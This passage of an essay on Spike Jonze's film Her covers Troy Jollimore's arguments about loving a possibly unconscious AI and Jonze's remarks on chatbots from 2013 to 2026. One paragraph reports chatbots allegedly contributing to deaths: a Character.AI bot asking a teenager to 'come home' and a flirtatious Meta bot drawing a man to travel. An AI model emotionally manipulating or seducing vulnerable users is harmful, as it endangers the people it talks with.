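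The philosopher Troy Jollimore treats this doubt most carefully. In *This Endless Space between the Words* (2015), he accepts that people may well fall in love with computers and that some of them may be happy, but he worries that such a relationship could feel satisfying and still lack most of what people want from love. They want their lover to be glad to see them, to enjoy a piece of music with them and to understand them reasonably well, all of which requires a lover who has experiences. He asks the reader to imagine a lover who pretends perfectly and feels nothing. The reader might never notice, but the relationship would be much worse than the reader believed. He adds that Theodore would lose most of his own pleasure in sex with Samantha if he knew that she felt nothing.

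Jollimore's main opponent is David Levy, who argued in a 2007 book on love and sex with robots that a robot that behaves as if it had emotions should count as having them. Jollimore replies that a doll with a tape player and a timer inside could cry when nobody had touched it for a while, and so behave as if it were lonely, but nobody would conclude that it suffers. Samantha is vastly more sophisticated, and he grants that she might be conscious, but he thinks her saying so can't settle the matter. Viewers also learn almost nothing from the film about how she works.

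Jollimore recommends "a sensible agnosticism". He thinks people should play it safe with a being like Samantha by not destroying her or making her show signs of pain, in case she can suffer, and by not starting a romance with her, in case she can't love. The advice about suffering is persuasive, but the advice about romance is less so, because if Samantha might be conscious, turning her down might hurt her, and then there is no obviously safe choice. Jollimore also says Theodore is probably deceiving himself, which goes further than agnosticism allows.

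Jonze could reply more briefly that he made Samantha conscious when he invented her. If viewers accept that premise, Jollimore's first objection no longer applies to the film, though he has other objections that still would.

Jollimore questions whether Samantha is a single person who lasts over time. He argues that memories alone can't make someone the same person, because people misremember. Suppose Dan and Bobby both remember eating cake at Dan's tenth birthday party, but Bobby's mother didn't let him have any. Jollimore says Dan's memory is the true one because Dan's body was there eating the cake. Samantha has no body and may run on different hardware from one day to the next, so there may be no continuing Samantha for Theodore to love. This is probably his weakest argument. A true memory needs the right history, and a stored record of a conversation can have that history even if someone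 later copies it to another machine.

Jollimore's objection about physical presence is better, and it counts against comparing Samantha to a woman in another city. He points out that couples who live apart turn to phone sex because they can't be in the same room, and they know it is a substitute. They are imagining each other's real bodies, whereas Theodore has to invent one for Samantha. Jollimore also cites the psychologist William James, who thought that if you took away the bodily sensations from a strong emotion, such as the racing heart in anger, no emotion would be left. If James was right, Samantha can't be angry or in love, but Jollimore allows that she might have something like the sensations people feel in a missing limb.

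Jollimore is most convincing about Samantha's 641 other lovers. Samantha tells Theodore that the heart isn't like a box that gets filled up, and Theodore says, "You're mine or you're not mine." Jollimore thinks Theodore is broadly right, because people care about their share of a lover's attention as well as the amount. He borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea that lovers' well-being is tied together, so that when something bad happens to one, it also happens to the other. Samantha's happiness can hardly depend much on how Theodore's day went if she has 641 other lovers. She has also read all his emails, while he has seen only a tiny part of her life.

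This argument doesn't depend on doubting that Samantha is conscious, and it is close to what breaks the couple up. But Jollimore supports it by appealing to how people generally think of romantic love. Somebody who loves two people might use Jonze's point about society's definitions to reply that exclusivity is just the kind of rule that societies impose and later drop. Theodore and Samantha are badly matched because he wants exclusivity and can't have it, but that isn't enough to show that she doesn't love him.

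Jollimore ends by saying that Theodore wants someone to really care for him, not just to feel that someone does. Jonze seems to have wanted something similar when he first talked to a chatbot.

### Alicebot and Siri

The chatbot was probably Alicebot, also called ALICE, which the programmer Richard Wallace first released in 1995. It compared what a user typed with a large set of patterns and sent back the reply that went with the best match. It had the persona of a young woman and, according to The Conversation, won the Loebner Prize three times, an annual award for the program that came closest to passing for a human in conversation.

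Jonze followed a link to the chatbot about ten years before *Her* came out. He told Monks Kaufman that he asked it, "Why are you so fat?" It replied that this wasn't very nice. He said it was true, and the chatbot kept answering back. For about 20 seconds he had a "buzz" from how funny it was. At the press conference he described the buzz as the feeling that "this thing is listening to me". Then he noticed that it was "just parroting things it had heard before", and decided it was a clever program but not intelligent.

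He forgot about the idea for a long time. When he came back to it, he gave the man a conscious partner instead of Alicebot and wondered, in Balfour's transcript, what would happen "if you had a real relationship". He seems to be saying that the partner's consciousness would make the relationship real. The wording is probably deliberate, because he also told SBS about a "fully formed consciousness".

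He had no romantic ideas about the software of 2013 either. In Mother Jones' *No, "Her" Director Spike Jonze Does Not Look at Siri in a Sexual Light*, the interviewer asked if making the film had changed how he saw Siri sexually, emotionally or intellectually. "All the above!" he joked, and then said no, not at all. He called Siri "such a different thing" and said it "doesn't really do all that much". The second reason is weaker now that chatbots do a great deal, but the first could still hold if he meant that Samantha has a mind and Siri doesn't.

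### What he said at Vibecon

Jonze spoke in June 2026 at Vibecon, Replit's conference in New York. Dazed's *What Went Down at the inaugural vibecon* (2026), which Replit sponsored, gives the conference dates as 17 and 18 June. Yildirim says Jonze's talk was on Wednesday, the first day.

Jonze told the audience that today's chatbots were similar to Samantha on the surface, "but to me personally, not similar". He called AIs that pretend to be human "manipulative". He said children needed to grow up knowing that these systems would be very convincing and seductive, and also useful and powerful, but that "they're still just a system, an incredible system of pattern recognition".

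Jonze isn't hostile to AI in general. He used it to animate a nightmare of about half a minute in *The Tiger*, a short film he made for Gucci with the director Halina Reijn. But he complained that, as an artistic tool, it makes something so quickly that it gives you "the illusion that you're really making something". He has a similar complaint about chatbots, which can give people the illusion that someone is there.

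Yildirim mentions deaths to which that illusion may have contributed. A 14-year-old killed himself moments after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly asked him to "come home" to it, and a cognitively impaired man died on his way to New York to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot.

### Whether he changed his mind

Jonze's opinion of real chatbots stayed much the same between his 2013 and 2026 interviews. By 2013 he had already tried one and found it a clever program, and he had dismissed Siri. The only AI whose love he defended was one he had made up and given a consciousness. His description went from "clever" to "incredible" in 2026, but the interviews mostly don't support the idea that he made a tender film about loving an AI and then took fright when he saw the real thing.

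But somebody in love with a chatbot could, in good faith, cite some of Jonze's remarks as support. When he talked about Harold and Maude or the leap of faith, he didn't say that the partner must be conscious. His remark to SBS that love takes place in people's heads could also apply to a man in love with a program. He asked Mottram, "Is artificial intelligence less than our intelligence?" Jonze was most likely talking about Samantha and assuming she had a mind, but he could have been clearer.

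The charge of manipulation is the new element in Jonze's 2026 remarks. He hadn't always used the word as a criticism. He told Monks Kaufman that "all of filmmaking is a manipulation", down to where you put the camera, and that he wanted it to be honest. People watching *Her* know that an actress is reading Samantha's lines, but a lonely person may know that a chatbot is software and still find it hard to keep in mind, especially if its makers designed it to sound human. A trace of the same objection appears in the film when Theodore quarrels with Samantha about her sighing.

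Jonze's other contrast with current AI was Samantha's autonomy. The psychologist Julia Mossbridge told The Ringer in 2023 that it is very hard to really fall in love with something "that doesn't have the choice to not love you". The same article describes what happens with Replika, a companion chatbot that then had 2 million active users. In February 2023 the company switched off erotic chat, citing safety concerns about minors, and many users were furious. Another user wrote about ending a romance by dressing the chatbot's avatar as a princess, kissing it on the cheek and deleting the app. In the first case the company changed the relationship and in the second the customer ended it, whereas Samantha ended hers with Theodore herself. (Autonomy isn't the same as consciousness, of course. A company could easily build a chatbot that sometimes dumps people.)

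Jonze's position is weakest on how he knows that today's chatbots aren't conscious. He found out that Alicebot wasn't by talking to it until its replies made that clear. He says the new ones are very convincing, so he can't use that test any more and relies on a description of how they work. But "pattern recognition" might also describe much of what brains do, and he has never said what Samantha has in addition. It is also slightly odd to be sure that a chatbot doesn't see the world at all while being unsure, after years of marriage, how your wife sees it.

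He could answer that the evidence is different. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a chatbot would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any, and its words are poor evidence that it does. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, rejects this caution. He asked The Ringer how anyone can tell whether a crying baby is faking, and said that people assume it isn't. Jollimore's doll, which also cries, is a good answer to him. It shows that crying alone isn't enough to establish feeling, although it doesn't show that chatbots feel nothing.

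The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in a 2025 paper, *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness*, that the evidence doesn't justify a verdict either way on whether AI is conscious. Scientists have learned what they know about consciousness by studying living organisms, and he thinks there are serious obstacles to applying that knowledge to AI. If he is right, Jonze is too confident in saying "still just a system," and so is anyone who feels sure that their chatbot loves them.

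Researchers can measure how chatbots affect users without settling whether the love is real. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether it used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. People who used the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but the difference shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more.
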